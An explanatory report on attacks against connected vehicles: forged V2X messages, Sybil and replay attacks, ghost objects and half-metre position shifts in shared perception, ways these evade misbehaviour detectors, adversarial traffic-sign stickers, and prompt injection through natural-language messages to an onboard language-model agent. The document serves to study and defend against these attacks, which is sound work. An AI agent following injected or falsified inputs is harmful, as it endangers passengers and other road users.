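# How false vehicle messages and manipulated sensors mislead a car's onboard AI agent

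## The layers of a connected vehicle and what its reasoning agent receives

A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians' devices and mobile networks. This is called V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, communication. Many connected vehicles also automate some or all of the driving, and developers have begun to give them a reasoning agent, which is an onboard AI component, usually a language model or a closely related model, that interprets the situation and proposes how to drive. The agent gets its information about the road from sensors, radio messages, maps and the car's own instruments, mostly after other software has processed the data. In an upstream attack, an attacker falsifies this information without tampering with the agent itself.

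Suppose a car on a road with an 80 km/h limit receives a false message that maintenance work has reduced the limit to 40 km/h. The message appears to come from a roadside unit, a fixed radio station that sends vehicles warnings, signal timings and speed limits. The agent proposes a lower speed, the safety software does not flag slow driving as dangerous, and the car slows down. The attacker has not broken into any part of the vehicle, and each component has done its job with the information it had. Eslami and Yu (2025) tested a language model on this case in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, and it lowered its target speeds. A car travelling at half the speed of the traffic around it is a hazard, and the same channel can also carry false reports of road closures and obstacles.

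### How data travels through the car

The first layer is the car's sensors. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the returns, which gives accurate distances by day or night. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, and it performs better in rain and fog. Most automated cars also have ultrasonic sensors for short distances, a satellite positioning receiver, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. All of these respond to physical signals from outside. Eslami and Yu point out that an attacker can therefore alter what the sensors measure without breaching any internal system.

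The car also receives data by radio. According to the survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026), most V2X traffic travels over either a short-range system that uses a variant of the Wi-Fi standard or a cellular system that works directly between vehicles or through the mobile network. V2X is useful because a roadside unit or an oncoming vehicle can often see what the car's own sensors cannot, such as what is behind a lorry or around a corner. Maps, traffic information and software updates also arrive over mobile connections, from servers that may supply a whole fleet.

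Fusion combines the sensor data and the messages into one estimate of the surroundings. Vehicles can share what they perceive in three forms. Raw sensor data preserves the most information but takes the most bandwidth. Finished conclusions, such as a list of detected objects, take little bandwidth but leave out the context. Most current designs send something in between, the numerical features that a neural network has extracted from the raw data. The choice affects security because it determines how much data the receiving car can inspect. A bare report of a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead includes no image or point cloud that could confirm or contradict it. If fusion accepts a false report like this, its estimate will include a ghost object, one that does not exist.

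Fusion produces a scene summary, a condensed description in numbers or words of details such as how many vehicles are present, their positions and speeds, and the road's speed limit. The reasoning agent uses this summary to propose a manoeuvre, which a safety check accepts or rejects under fixed rules. If the proposal is accepted, conventional planning and control software turns it into steering, braking and acceleration through electronic control units, small computers connected by the car's internal network.

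The control layer also sends speed, acceleration, steering angle and braking state back up to the agent, which uses these status signals to assess the vehicle's condition. The agent therefore gets its information about the car indirectly, as it does its information about the road. Eslami and Yu describe an attacker on the internal network who falsifies the status signals, causing the agent to switch modes needlessly or adopt a driving profile meant for a degraded vehicle.

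Not all vehicles separate these layers so clearly. The robotaxi company Waymo reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has moved from many specialised modules (one to detect pedestrians, another to track cars) towards fewer, larger models. It treats its detailed maps as another input alongside cameras, lidar and radar. Other developers go further and train a single model that turns camera images into a path. Such a model produces no separate scene summary between fusion and planning for anyone to inspect.

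### The roles that Eslami and Yu propose

Eslami and Yu (December 2025) give the most explicit account of where a reasoning agent would sit. They divide the work between two agents and a safety check. The Personal Agent models what the user wants, and the Driving Strategy Agent proposes manoeuvres. The safety check applies rules without memory or reasoning, and is deliberately not an agent. The permissions are as follows.

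| Component | Reads | Writes | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent | The user's speech and other cues; its own long-term record of preferences and habits; navigation, traffic, charging and municipal services; cloud assistants | Descriptions of the user's goals, for the Driving Strategy Agent; new entries in its long-term record | Propose or approve manoeuvres; reach planning and control directly |
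| Driving Strategy Agent | The Personal Agent's descriptions; scene summaries; traffic conditions and regulations; V2X messages, roadside broadcasts and fleet guidance; the car's status signals | Structured proposals, such as a lane change, a following distance, a target speed or a preferred route | Command the steering, brakes or motor |
| Safety check | The proposals, which it compares with fixed limits on collision distance, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), road geometry and traffic law | An approval, a request for revision, or a more cautious substitute | Reason, or remember earlier decisions |

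The division is meant to prevent any single component from interpreting the user's wishes, planning a manoeuvre and also authorising it. If an attacker takes over the Personal Agent, its harmful output must still pass through two further stages before it can affect the brakes. Both agents mostly offer assistance and summaries in a car with a human driver, but in an autonomous car their outputs go to the control software after passing the safety check.

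Eslami and Yu decided against adding an agent to coordinate the others because a component with such wide privileges would give attackers more to target. They also left out an AI safety monitor for now, though they think a tightly restricted one could be useful later for checking whether a proposal makes sense in context. The rule-based check only compares the plan with physical and legal limits, so the false speed limit passes.

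The permissions restrict writing much more than reading. The Driving Strategy Agent can learn of roadworks from a V2X broadcast or from the Personal Agent, which may have queried a traffic server. If one false report fed both sources, they would appear to the agent to agree independently. Separating roles does not prevent this, because neither component has exceeded its authority.

Eslami and Yu score fifteen threats from 4 to 16 by adding ratings for safety impact, stealth, persistence and distortion of goals. A threat's score can vary widely with what the agent is allowed to do. False messages in the channels agents use to coordinate score 6 in a manually driven car whose AI has little autonomy, but 14 in a self-driving car whose AI plans and adapts its own objectives. Eslami and Yu assigned the ratings by judgement, so the scores rank concerns and do not estimate how often attacks occur.

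The architecture is still a proposal, and the paper names no manufacturer that uses it. The experiments ran Llama 3.1, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, on descriptions of a handful of driving situations. The paper lists simulation and prototypes as future work. It also acknowledges that the two agents might share memory and processors in a real car, which would create dependencies that the diagram leaves out.

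### Three routes into the agent

Eslami and Yu's agent receives a summary of the scene. In their small working example, Llama 3.1 read descriptions of the road and its infrastructure and produced target speeds. An agent of this type never handles photographs or lidar returns. If the summary gives a speed limit of 40, the agent can't check the sign itself. Only another entry in the summary, or a component that still has the raw data, can give a reason to doubt the figure.

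Camera images are the second route, and the best-documented systems that use it are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. Each is a vision-language-action model, a single model that takes in images and text and outputs a driving path, in this case with a written explanation. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) describes an early member of the family, Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It receives video from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It returns 64 points marking where the car should be over the next 6.4 seconds, along with an explanation such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane."

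The newest onboard version accepts slightly more kinds of input. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), Alpamayo 2 Edge takes in camera video, motion history, navigation instructions in text, and optional questions about the scene. The list doesn't include V2X messages, so a forged notice from a roadside unit would have to reach the model through the navigation text or act on some other part of the car. An altered road sign, however, goes straight into the model's input, with no fusion stage to check it against a map first. The motion history can also be falsified, because it depends on the car's own instruments.

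The third route is natural language from other vehicles. One car might tell another, in a sentence, that it is about to merge or that a cyclist is hidden behind a van. This route is the least mature of the three and is still at the research stage, with no equivalent of Alpamayo that a carmaker could order. *Security in Collaborative Driving* describes language models for cooperating vehicles as a growing research direction. In its account of today's cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data, features and detections. Sentences would add the risk of prompt injection, which the survey lists among the new threats. A language model receives instructions and information in the same form, so a message from a stranger's car could contain text that the model follows as a command.

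### Which vehicles carry a reasoning agent

Carmakers and robotaxi operators now freely describe their systems as reasoning, but the term covers quite different uses of a language model. The model may choose the car's path, help other software understand a scene, or only chat with the passengers. Industry documents from the second half of 2026 give enough detail to partly sort the systems by these uses.

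NVIDIA presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, which it released to developers in November 2026, as a model that drives. The model has 2 billion parameters and is designed to fit NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor in-car computer. It saves computing time by writing out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it. According to a machine-written summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj needed 8 to 15 seconds per sample to run Alpamayo R1 on a single data-centre processor. They were running a research evaluation and had no reason to optimise for speed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they do show why a large model cannot simply be moved into a car. On December 1 NVIDIA extended the Edge model to machines for farming, construction, mining and logistics. The November announcement offers the model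 to developers and is little evidence of what vehicles already on the road use.

The larger Alpamayo models mostly stay in the data centre. NVIDIA describes its open Alpamayo model as a teacher model that generates driving paths and reasoning traces. Developers use these to train smaller models that run in the vehicle, a process called distillation. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports the same arrangement for Alpamayo 2 Super, whose licence permits commercial use.

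Mercedes-Benz is the hardest case to classify. Electrek reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed the Mercedes CLA would be the first production car to ship with NVIDIA's entire driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. NVIDIA itself describes its Mercedes software more vaguely, presenting Alpamayo as something partners use to build their own systems and adding that the production software refines "these AI capabilities". That could mean the car runs a reasoning model or a conventional model that learned from one.

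The resulting product, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is on sale in China and North America, and selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich are due to get it at the end of 2026. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco) reports that it handles lane changes, junctions and traffic lights along a whole route while the driver keeps watch. That makes it Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, although it is marketed as "Level 2++". Alpamayo 2 Edge cannot have been driving the car that the same outlet tried in California in spring 2026, because that car used NVIDIA's Orin computer, while the model targets Thor and came out months later. It is unclear whether an earlier related model was driving it. *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists Level 4 operation, where the car needs no human supervision within set conditions, as a development objective. Motorionline's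 *Mercedes-Benz e NVIDIA ampliano la partnership sulla guida* names Alpamayo as part of that next generation.

Waymo runs cars without drivers and uses language models in two separate places, one of which is scene understanding. It credits vision-language models with improving the system's reasoning about a scene, and gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The example is about interpreting what the officer means, so it is weak evidence that a language model picks the path. Whatever picks the path, a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. This layer occupies the same position as the plain rule-checker that Eslami and Yu have in mind, but Waymo describes it as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI.

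The other place is the cabin. Passengers in Waymo's new Ojai vehicles can talk to Google's Gemini about the music, the temperature or the building they are passing. Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, reports that they can also ask it to pull over, but that Gemini controls neither movement nor routing and has no access to live driving data. 钟 (2026), in *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验*, explains that the driving system decides when and where to stop. This comes close to a Personal Agent with most of its powers removed. A fully driverless taxi with such a limited assistant also illustrates Eslami and Yu's point that a car's autonomy is independent of the autonomy of the AI agents in it.

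The false speed limit example at the start therefore combines a language model that influences the car's speed with a radio channel that supplies its input. These products either keep the two apart or do not document them together. Alpamayo 2 Edge has a model that influences speed, while Gemini in the Ojai neither influences speed nor receives input from such a channel.

### Attackers by access

How an attacker can falsify the data the agent receives depends on what they can reach. An attacker at the roadside needs the least access. Without credentials or access to any software, they can alter a sign, repaint a lane marking, or direct laser light at a lidar so that it registers a false obstacle. These attacks affect whichever vehicles pass. If the agent reasons from camera images, altering a sign or lane marking directly changes the model's input.

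An attacker within radio range who has no valid credentials can transmit to the car, but cannot forge a signed message if the receiver verifies signatures. They can still jam the channel, or record a genuine warning and send it again later as if it were current, which is a replay attack. Over cellular links and internet services, an attacker who goes through a server can be anywhere.

The insider holds valid credentials, perhaps from a stolen unit or a compromised roadside station, so the false messages carry correct signatures. An insider with several sets of credentials can mount a Sybil attack, posing as many vehicles all reporting the same traffic jam. Eslami and Yu do not specify which credentials their attacker used to announce the false speed limit. The attack would require an insider if receivers check signatures properly, but otherwise a transmitter within range would be enough.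 In either case, the false message would look to the agent like any other from the infrastructure.

Access to the in-vehicle network is harder to get but gives an attacker far more power. Forged messages on that network can directly operate the brakes or steering, so an attacker who wants a crash doesn't need to mislead the agent. Falsifying the status signals is less noticeable. The car keeps driving itself, but with incorrect information about its own speed or condition.

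Attackers in the software supply chain act before a trip begins. They may tamper with an update, a map, a model's weights or its training data, and one successful attack can spread to every vehicle that installs the result. In the teacher arrangement that NVIDIA describes, the output of a data-centre model is used to train the model in the car, so a fault planted in the first can carry over to the second. Sensors are of limited help in finding such a fault. In the case that Eslami and Yu consider, the attacker alters the software that writes the scene summary, so the agent receives a false account of the road even though the cameras, lidar and radar all record it correctly.

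## False messages from other vehicles and roadside units

A V2X message is a short digital record that a vehicle or roadside unit broadcasts to every receiver in range. The most common kind contains the time and the sender's temporary identity, position, speed, acceleration and heading. The receiving car uses this information to work out where the sender is and where it is going. Other kinds warn of events such as an accident, or list objects that the sender's sensors have detected.

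North America and Europe use different message formats. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the North American messages, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines the European ones. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the main types as follows.

| Message | Region | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Safety Message (BSM) | North America | The sender's own position and motion |
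| Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | Europe | The same kind of information as the BSM |
| Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) | Europe | A hazard or event, such as an accident or emergency braking ahead |
| Collective Perception Message (CPM) | Europe | Objects that the sender's sensors have detected, such as vehicles and pedestrians |

A vehicle normally sends a BSM ten times a second, and a CAM between one and ten times a second depending on how quickly its motion is changing. Nearly all of the content is numbers and codes in fixed fields, so a sender can enter wrong numbers but has little room for hidden text instructions, which are a danger to agents that read free-form messages.

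### What a signature proves

Anyone with a suitable radio can broadcast a correctly formatted message, so receivers need a way to reject unauthorised senders. Each vehicle holds a private key, a secret number it uses to compute a signature for every message. An authority issues a certificate for the matching public key, which receivers use to check the signature. If an attacker changes even one digit of the message, the check fails. Certificates also list the kinds of message the holder may send, so receivers should reject a speed limit from a sender that poses as a roadside unit but has only an ordinary car's certificate.

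A permanent certificate would let anyone with a few receivers follow a car around a city. Vehicles therefore get sets of short-lived pseudonym certificates, which do not reveal the car's owner, and switch between them often. If a vehicle misbehaves, the authority can revoke its credentials by publishing a list of certificates that receivers should no longer trust.

The revocation list takes time to reach vehicles. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes the delay as a conflict between two requirements of IEEE 1609.2, the standard for securing these messages. Vehicles must change identities often to protect privacy, but revocation only works if every nearby vehicle knows which identities are bad. On a motorway or at a junction, a car can meet a compromised vehicle and drive out of its range before the revocation reaches it. The paper suggests shorter certificate lifetimes,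 faster distribution, and blocklists broadcast by roadside units. All three would need changes to the credential system, which no carmaker can make alone.

A valid signature proves that the sender used a key issued by an authority to an authorised device and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the content is true. A car with a faulty positioning receiver, or one whose owner has tampered with its software, still produces valid signatures for wrong positions.

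### Attacks with and without credentials

An outsider's forged message has no valid signature, so it works only against cars that skip the check or do it badly.

Jamming needs no key because it drowns out genuine messages with radio noise. The car receives no false messages, but it loses warnings about anything beyond the range of its own sensors. The danger depends on whether the car's planner recognises that it has lost a source or treats the silence as an empty road. In simulations where cars cooperated in natural language, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeCoop* that losing messages lowered an overall driving score from 55.9 to 39.6. Cars that did not cooperate at all scored 34.7.

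A replayed message is a copy of a genuine one, so its signature is valid. The usual defence is to check the time stamp, which the signature also covers, so a receiver with an accurate clock can reject a message that is too old. Very short delays are harder to catch because ordinary radio congestion also delays messages. An insider can pass the time check by copying old positions into a new message and signing it with a current key.

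Insiders can falsify any field they are allowed to send. They can report a false speed or position for their own car, or announce emergency braking that never happened. They can also report the motion of a ghost vehicle, which exists only in the messages. A single ghost in the lane ahead may make a following car brake.

In a Sybil attack, one insider sends false messages under many identities. Pseudonym certificates make this easier, because a car that legitimately holds several can use them at the same time. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) tests four variants of the attack, all using identities with valid certificates and keys. In one, the false vehicles form a pattern that looks like a traffic jam. Another replays earlier motion data to confuse the receiver's tracking of nearby vehicles. The other two are also meant to overload the network and the receivers' computers, one of them by requesting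 a new pseudonym for every message.

A Sybil attack is a problem for any defence that relies on agreement between vehicles, because one car can send messages under many pseudonyms. Ten reports of the same obstacle are normally good evidence that it exists, but they can all come from one attacker. *Sybil-TraceGuard* includes a physical limitation in its model of the attacker, who must send all the messages from the same radio chip. The false vehicles therefore all transmit from one place, which real vehicles spread over 200 metres of road should not do.

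*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) describes a method in which each vehicle signs a record of its trajectory and roadside units verify it. This prevents one car from claiming another car's trajectory, a trick that defeated earlier detectors. The authority that issued the pseudonyms can then act against both the attacker and the false identities. Because roadside units do the checking, the method offers little protection on roads without them.

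### From a false message to a collision

Gaber and colleagues measured what happens to traffic when cars act on false messages, whereas most research measures whether a detector notices them. They linked a traffic simulator to a radio simulator and built 76 types of message attack, covering false motion, false dimensions, replay, flooding, ghosts and Sybil identities. In each run, 1,870 vehicles were due to depart during an hour of simulated time. A fifth of them were attackers, and 150 of the others changed speed in response to the messages they received. The test was closed-loop, so a car that reacted to a false message moved differently and then broadcast its new motion to others.

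The run with false speed reports had the most collisions, 105, compared with 66 in the run with no attack. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (about 166 km/h). Software in the car behind calculated that there was room to speed up, and two seconds later that car hit the stationary one at about 24 km/h.

These totals don't estimate real crash rates, because Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's own safe-speed check whenever a car was acting on a message. They also switched off message signing, though that matters little for an insider attack. In a production car, working radar would have given the driving system a strong reason to brake for the stationary vehicle. The 66 collisions without any attack show how easily cars crashed in this set-up. All the runs also used one road network and one set of random seeds, so small differences between them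 mean little, such as the 61 collisions with replay attacks compared with 66 without an attack.

The sequences of events in individual collisions are better evidence than the totals. In the speed run, 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car that was following a command based on a false message. When attackers lied about the size of their vehicles, the number of collisions stayed at 66, but encounters in which two cars came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861. Flooding the channel produced roughly twice as many attacker messages as most other attacks but only 65 collisions, so the volume of false data was a poor predictor of its effect.

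A false message can also affect cars that never act on it directly. In another sequence from Gaber and colleagues, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and vehicle A began to move in response. A then broadcast its real motion, and vehicle B started moving too. B acted on an accurate message from an honest sender. Checking that message more carefully would not have helped, because the error was A's decision to move.

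### Checking whether a message is plausible

Signatures cannot establish that a message is true, so receivers also need misbehaviour detection, software that examines the content of messages for signs that it is false. The simplest form checks whether the reported movement is physically possible. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and sending ten messages a second moves 3 metres between messages. If its reported position jumps by 20 metres from one message to the next, it would have to be travelling at 200 metres per second, so the receiver can flag the message.

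The receiver has to divide the change in position by the change in the time stamps, because a car reporting its true position can move a long way between messages. If the radio loses six messages in a row, 0.7 seconds pass between the ones that arrive, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second will have moved 21 metres. At the same speed, a car that sends only one message a second moves 30 metres between messages. The receiver must also allow for some error in satellite positioning.

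Further checks compare the fields with one another. A car that reports a speed of 46 metres per second should not report the same position twice, so such a check could have caught the stationary car in the simulation if the attacker had changed only the speed. A receiver can also reject a sender whose claimed position is beyond radio range or inside a building.

A ghost that moves smoothly passes all these tests. If the attacker reports a position 3 metres further along the lane each time, with a matching speed and heading, the messages are indistinguishable from those of a real car. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* acknowledges that an attacker whose phantom vehicles follow plausible trajectories could evade its detector until the revocation arrives. A constant error is also hard to spot, because a car that always reports itself 5 metres to the left of its real position still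 appears to move normally. To detect either, the receiver needs a separate view of the same place, from its own sensors or from another vehicle it has reason to trust. That view is often missing around corners and behind lorries, where V2X is most useful.

### How well detectors perform

Researchers have tried to improve on fixed rules by training detectors on examples. Many use VeReMi, a family of simulated datasets in which every message is labelled as genuine or false. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested two detectors on five types of misbehaviour from VeReMi. One used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions and penalises mistakes, and considered messages as a sequence. The other was XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

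The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector catches, and a perfect score is 1. With complete data, the reinforcement-learning detector had F1 scores between 0.97 and 1.0 on false positions and speeds, and XGBoost between 0.72 and 0.98. Both did worst on messages with correct content but a deliberate delay, scoring 0.82 and 0.55 respectively. These messages are plausibly harder to detect because every value in them was true at some point.

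Real radio data has gaps. When Sedar and Kalalas removed 20% of the values at random, the reinforcement-learning detector's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.58 on one simple attack, in which a car keeps reporting the same position. The detector performed much better when the gaps followed a pattern.

The gaps were a more serious weakness when an attacker exploited them. Sedar and Kalalas filled the missing places with values chosen to look statistically ordinary, and tested this on random false speeds, which both detectors had handled well. The attacks got past the reinforcement-learning detector in 58% to 78% of cases. XGBoost did better, missing fewer than 1% under one pattern of gaps but about 35% with random gaps at the highest rate. When the attacker instead suppressed values in complete data, the ranking reversed, so the better choice for a carmaker depends on which attack it expects. The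 reinforcement-learning detector's score fell slowly to 0.93, while XGBoost's dropped abruptly to 0.83 because it began to flag many honest messages.

Sedar and Kalalas do not give a separate false-alarm rate, and the F1 score is a poor substitute because it depends on how common attackers are. According to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), 30% of the vehicles in VeReMi misbehave. Suppose a detector catches 95% of misbehaving vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In VeReMi's traffic, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. If only one vehicle in a thousand misbehaved, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. A car that braked or ignored its neighbours at every alarm would then mostly be reacting to honest drivers. The problem grows if the detector judges each message separately. If fifty neighbours each send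 ten messages a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean five false alarms every second.

It is also unclear how these detectors would handle attacks their designers had not thought of. Sedar and Kalalas report results only for known attack types. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025) addresses unseen attacks, but uses network traffic datasets containing intrusions such as password guessing. A detector of unusual network traffic may be unable to detect a properly formatted message from a car that does not exist. The paper calls for datasets that connect these two kinds of threat.

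Newer test data suggests that the high scores are partly due to easy attacks. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) report in *VeReMi NextGen* that the attacks in their dataset are harder to detect than those in VeReMi Extension, the version that Sedar and Kalalas used. The new dataset contains 15 attacks on European CAM messages and covers several driving styles and both city and motorway traffic.

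### When vehicles share what they see

Shared perception lets vehicles report what their sensors detect, such as a nearby cyclist, as well as their own motion. An insider attacker can therefore invent or hide other road users in addition to lying about its own car.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this risk, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. It assumes that the attacker controls one participating car, including its software, and falsifies the data before the car signs and sends it. The attacker cannot read the other cars' current sensor data in time to use it, so it prepares each false frame from the previous one, during the tenth of a second or so that a lidar takes to complete a scan.

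The researchers tested two attacks, inserting a ghost vehicle and removing a real one, in 300 simulated traffic scenes each. Each scene had three to five connected cars, with the target within 30 metres of the victim. The success rate depended on what data the cars exchanged.

| Data that the cars share | Ghost inserted | Real object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Neural-network features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
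| Lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The last row shows an asymmetry between adding and hiding objects. When cars share lists of objects, an attacker can easily add a false entry, but leaving out a real one achieves almost nothing if an honest car still reports the object. When cars share features, the attacker's data mixes with everyone else's before any car has identified an object, and it can cancel out what the others saw. The success criterion for ghosts was generous, since any overlap between the false object and the intended place counted.

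Zhang, Jin and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and added the attacks when replaying it, so no car was in danger. In one scene, the victim was turning right at a green light. The attack made a nonexistent object appear in 76% of frames when the cars shared lidar points and in 92% when they shared features, and Apollo, Baidu's driving software, stopped for it. In another scene, the attack hid an approaching vehicle while the victim was pulling out, and Apollo reported a collision.

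The paper's defence has the cars exchange a second, simpler kind of data. Each car draws a map of the road around it and marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. If one car marks an area as free while the shared result shows a vehicle there, something is wrong. The check takes 92 milliseconds, and in the Mcity scenes it raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. The abstract reports a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, but the results for the individual attacks are lower, at 81% to 84%. The method fails if no honest car can see the area. In the simulated scenes this was rare near the victim, where honest cars covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres.

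### Small errors instead of ghosts

Since then, researchers have mostly looked for false data that such checks do not flag. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attacker who shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by up to half a metre in each frame, without adding or removing any objects. The false position still overlaps the true one, so a map of free and occupied areas shows hardly any conflict. The change affects less than 0.04% of the feature data.

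A half-metre error would not matter in a single frame, but tracking software joins the positions from successive frames into a path, and prediction software extends that path into the future. A car that appears to drift towards the lane marking over several frames therefore appears to be changing lanes. In these experiments, the tracking error grew to about 1.4 metres, and the predicted path was wrong by 3 to 5 metres on average.

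Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested the consequences in a closed-loop simulation with real-time driving software. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked on a clear road and lost about half its speed within a second because a vehicle in the next lane seemed to be moving into its lane. In a separate set of 10 runs, the attacker made a stopped vehicle in the victim's lane appear to be outside it, and the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of them.

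The effect was weaker on recorded traffic, especially with real data. The attack brought the other vehicle's predicted path within 3 metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of the simulated recordings, but in only 7% to 11% of those from real roads. The difference may be partly because the vehicles in the real recordings were further apart to begin with. The attacker also needs a copy of the victim's perception model, or a similar model, and a suitable vehicle nearby.

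Existing defences detected few of these attacks. The map comparison from the earlier study caught 5% to 13% of them when set to allow 5% false alarms. LUCIA, a 2025 defence that scores how much each car's features differ from the others', caught at most 9%. Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a detector that examines only the features around nearby objects that affect the driving decision, so that averaging does not hide a local change. It caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated traffic and about half in real recordings, again with 5% false alarms. At ten frames a second, that rate could mean a false alarm every two seconds for each object, unless the car waits for several alarms in a row.

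An attacker can also evade the new detector, which looks for unusually strong features. The attacker strengthens its features to outweigh those from honest cars that see the vehicle in its true place. Without this extra strength, the detector caught only 9% to 15% of single-frame attacks, and the weaker attacks still placed the vehicle roughly where the attacker wanted in 42% to 68% of cases. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore describe their defence as a way to limit what an attacker can do, not as a cure.

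Other attacks focus on timing. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) studies which parts of the scene the cooperating cars can see in common, and uses this to choose when and where a false object will be believable over several frames. Putting the object in a blind spot limits the damage it can do. Zhang, Zhang and Mao examined an example from an earlier blind-spot attack in which the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim, too far away to make it brake hard.

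Many defences check whether the cars agree. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes one called ROBOSAC, in which a car combines its own view with data from random groups of neighbours until it finds a group whose results match what it sees. This works against an attacker who causes large disagreements. In the tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, ROBOSAC caught at most 5% of small shifts in position, because the false position was close enough to the true one to count as agreement.

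None of these experiments included a reasoning agent, but they show what one might receive if it reads a scene summary produced from shared data. The summary could describe a real vehicle, seen by several cars, with a slightly wrong position and a very wrong predicted path. It would contain nothing obviously false for the agent to question.

### V2X on the road

These attacks can only harm vehicles that have a V2X radio and act on what it receives. The three largest markets are adopting V2X in different ways. The US Department of Transportation published a national plan in August 2024 to equip a fifth of the National Highway System by 2028, and the Federal Communications Commission adopted technical rules for cellular V2X that November. In Europe, Volkswagen began fitting the Golf with a Wi-Fi-based system in 2019, which shows warnings to the driver. China has favoured the cellular system,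 and in July 2024 its ministries chose 20 cities and groups of cities for trials that connect vehicles, roads and cloud services until 2026.

Targets and trials do not show how many cars in 2026 change speed in response to a message without the driver's involvement. That number matters more for these attacks than the number of radios, because a false dashboard warning can startle or mislead a driver, but the driver can also look at the road and ignore it.

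Shared perception is further from ordinary use than basic warnings. In 2023 ETSI published its current specification for messages that list detected objects, but the strongest attacks target the exchange of neural-network features, which requires cars to have compatible models. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested academic software and note that commercial systems may contain undisclosed defences. A driver in 2026 is therefore more likely to encounter a false hazard warning than a vehicle whose apparent position an attacker has shifted by half a metre.

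## Manipulated cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning

Many checks on V2X messages use the car's own sensors to confirm what a message reports. An attacker can mislead the sensors too, by changing the light or radio waves that reach them. A sensor's reading is right only under certain physical conditions. A lidar reading, for example, is right only if the returning light is the echo of the lidar's own pulse. Sensor attacks break one of these conditions, but the sensor itself usually keeps working normally.

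### Traffic signs

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. Recognition software, normally a neural network, compares patterns in the image with those it learned from photographs of signs. It does not rely on the same features as a human driver, and attackers can exploit the difference. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures derived from STOP signs, leaving out one feature at a time. When the lettering was left out, people recognised the pictures as STOP signs 19% of the time, while the software did so 82% of the time.

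A hiding attack stops the software from detecting a real sign, usually with stickers. An appearing attack makes it detect a sign that does not exist, using a picture that people would take for something else. An attacker can also make the software misread a real sign. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* describes an early example, in which tape on the 3 of a 35 mph sign made two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported an attack on a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions.

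The first large-scale test, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), suggested that commercial cars were harder to fool than those early results had implied. It was published as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The team tried three published hiding attacks on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each sticker to fool one of two publicly available networks, in the hope that it would also fool the car.

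The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network worked, each in all three attempts. Both involved a STOP sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested whether the attacks carried over from one research model to another. An attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had a published rate of 18.9%.

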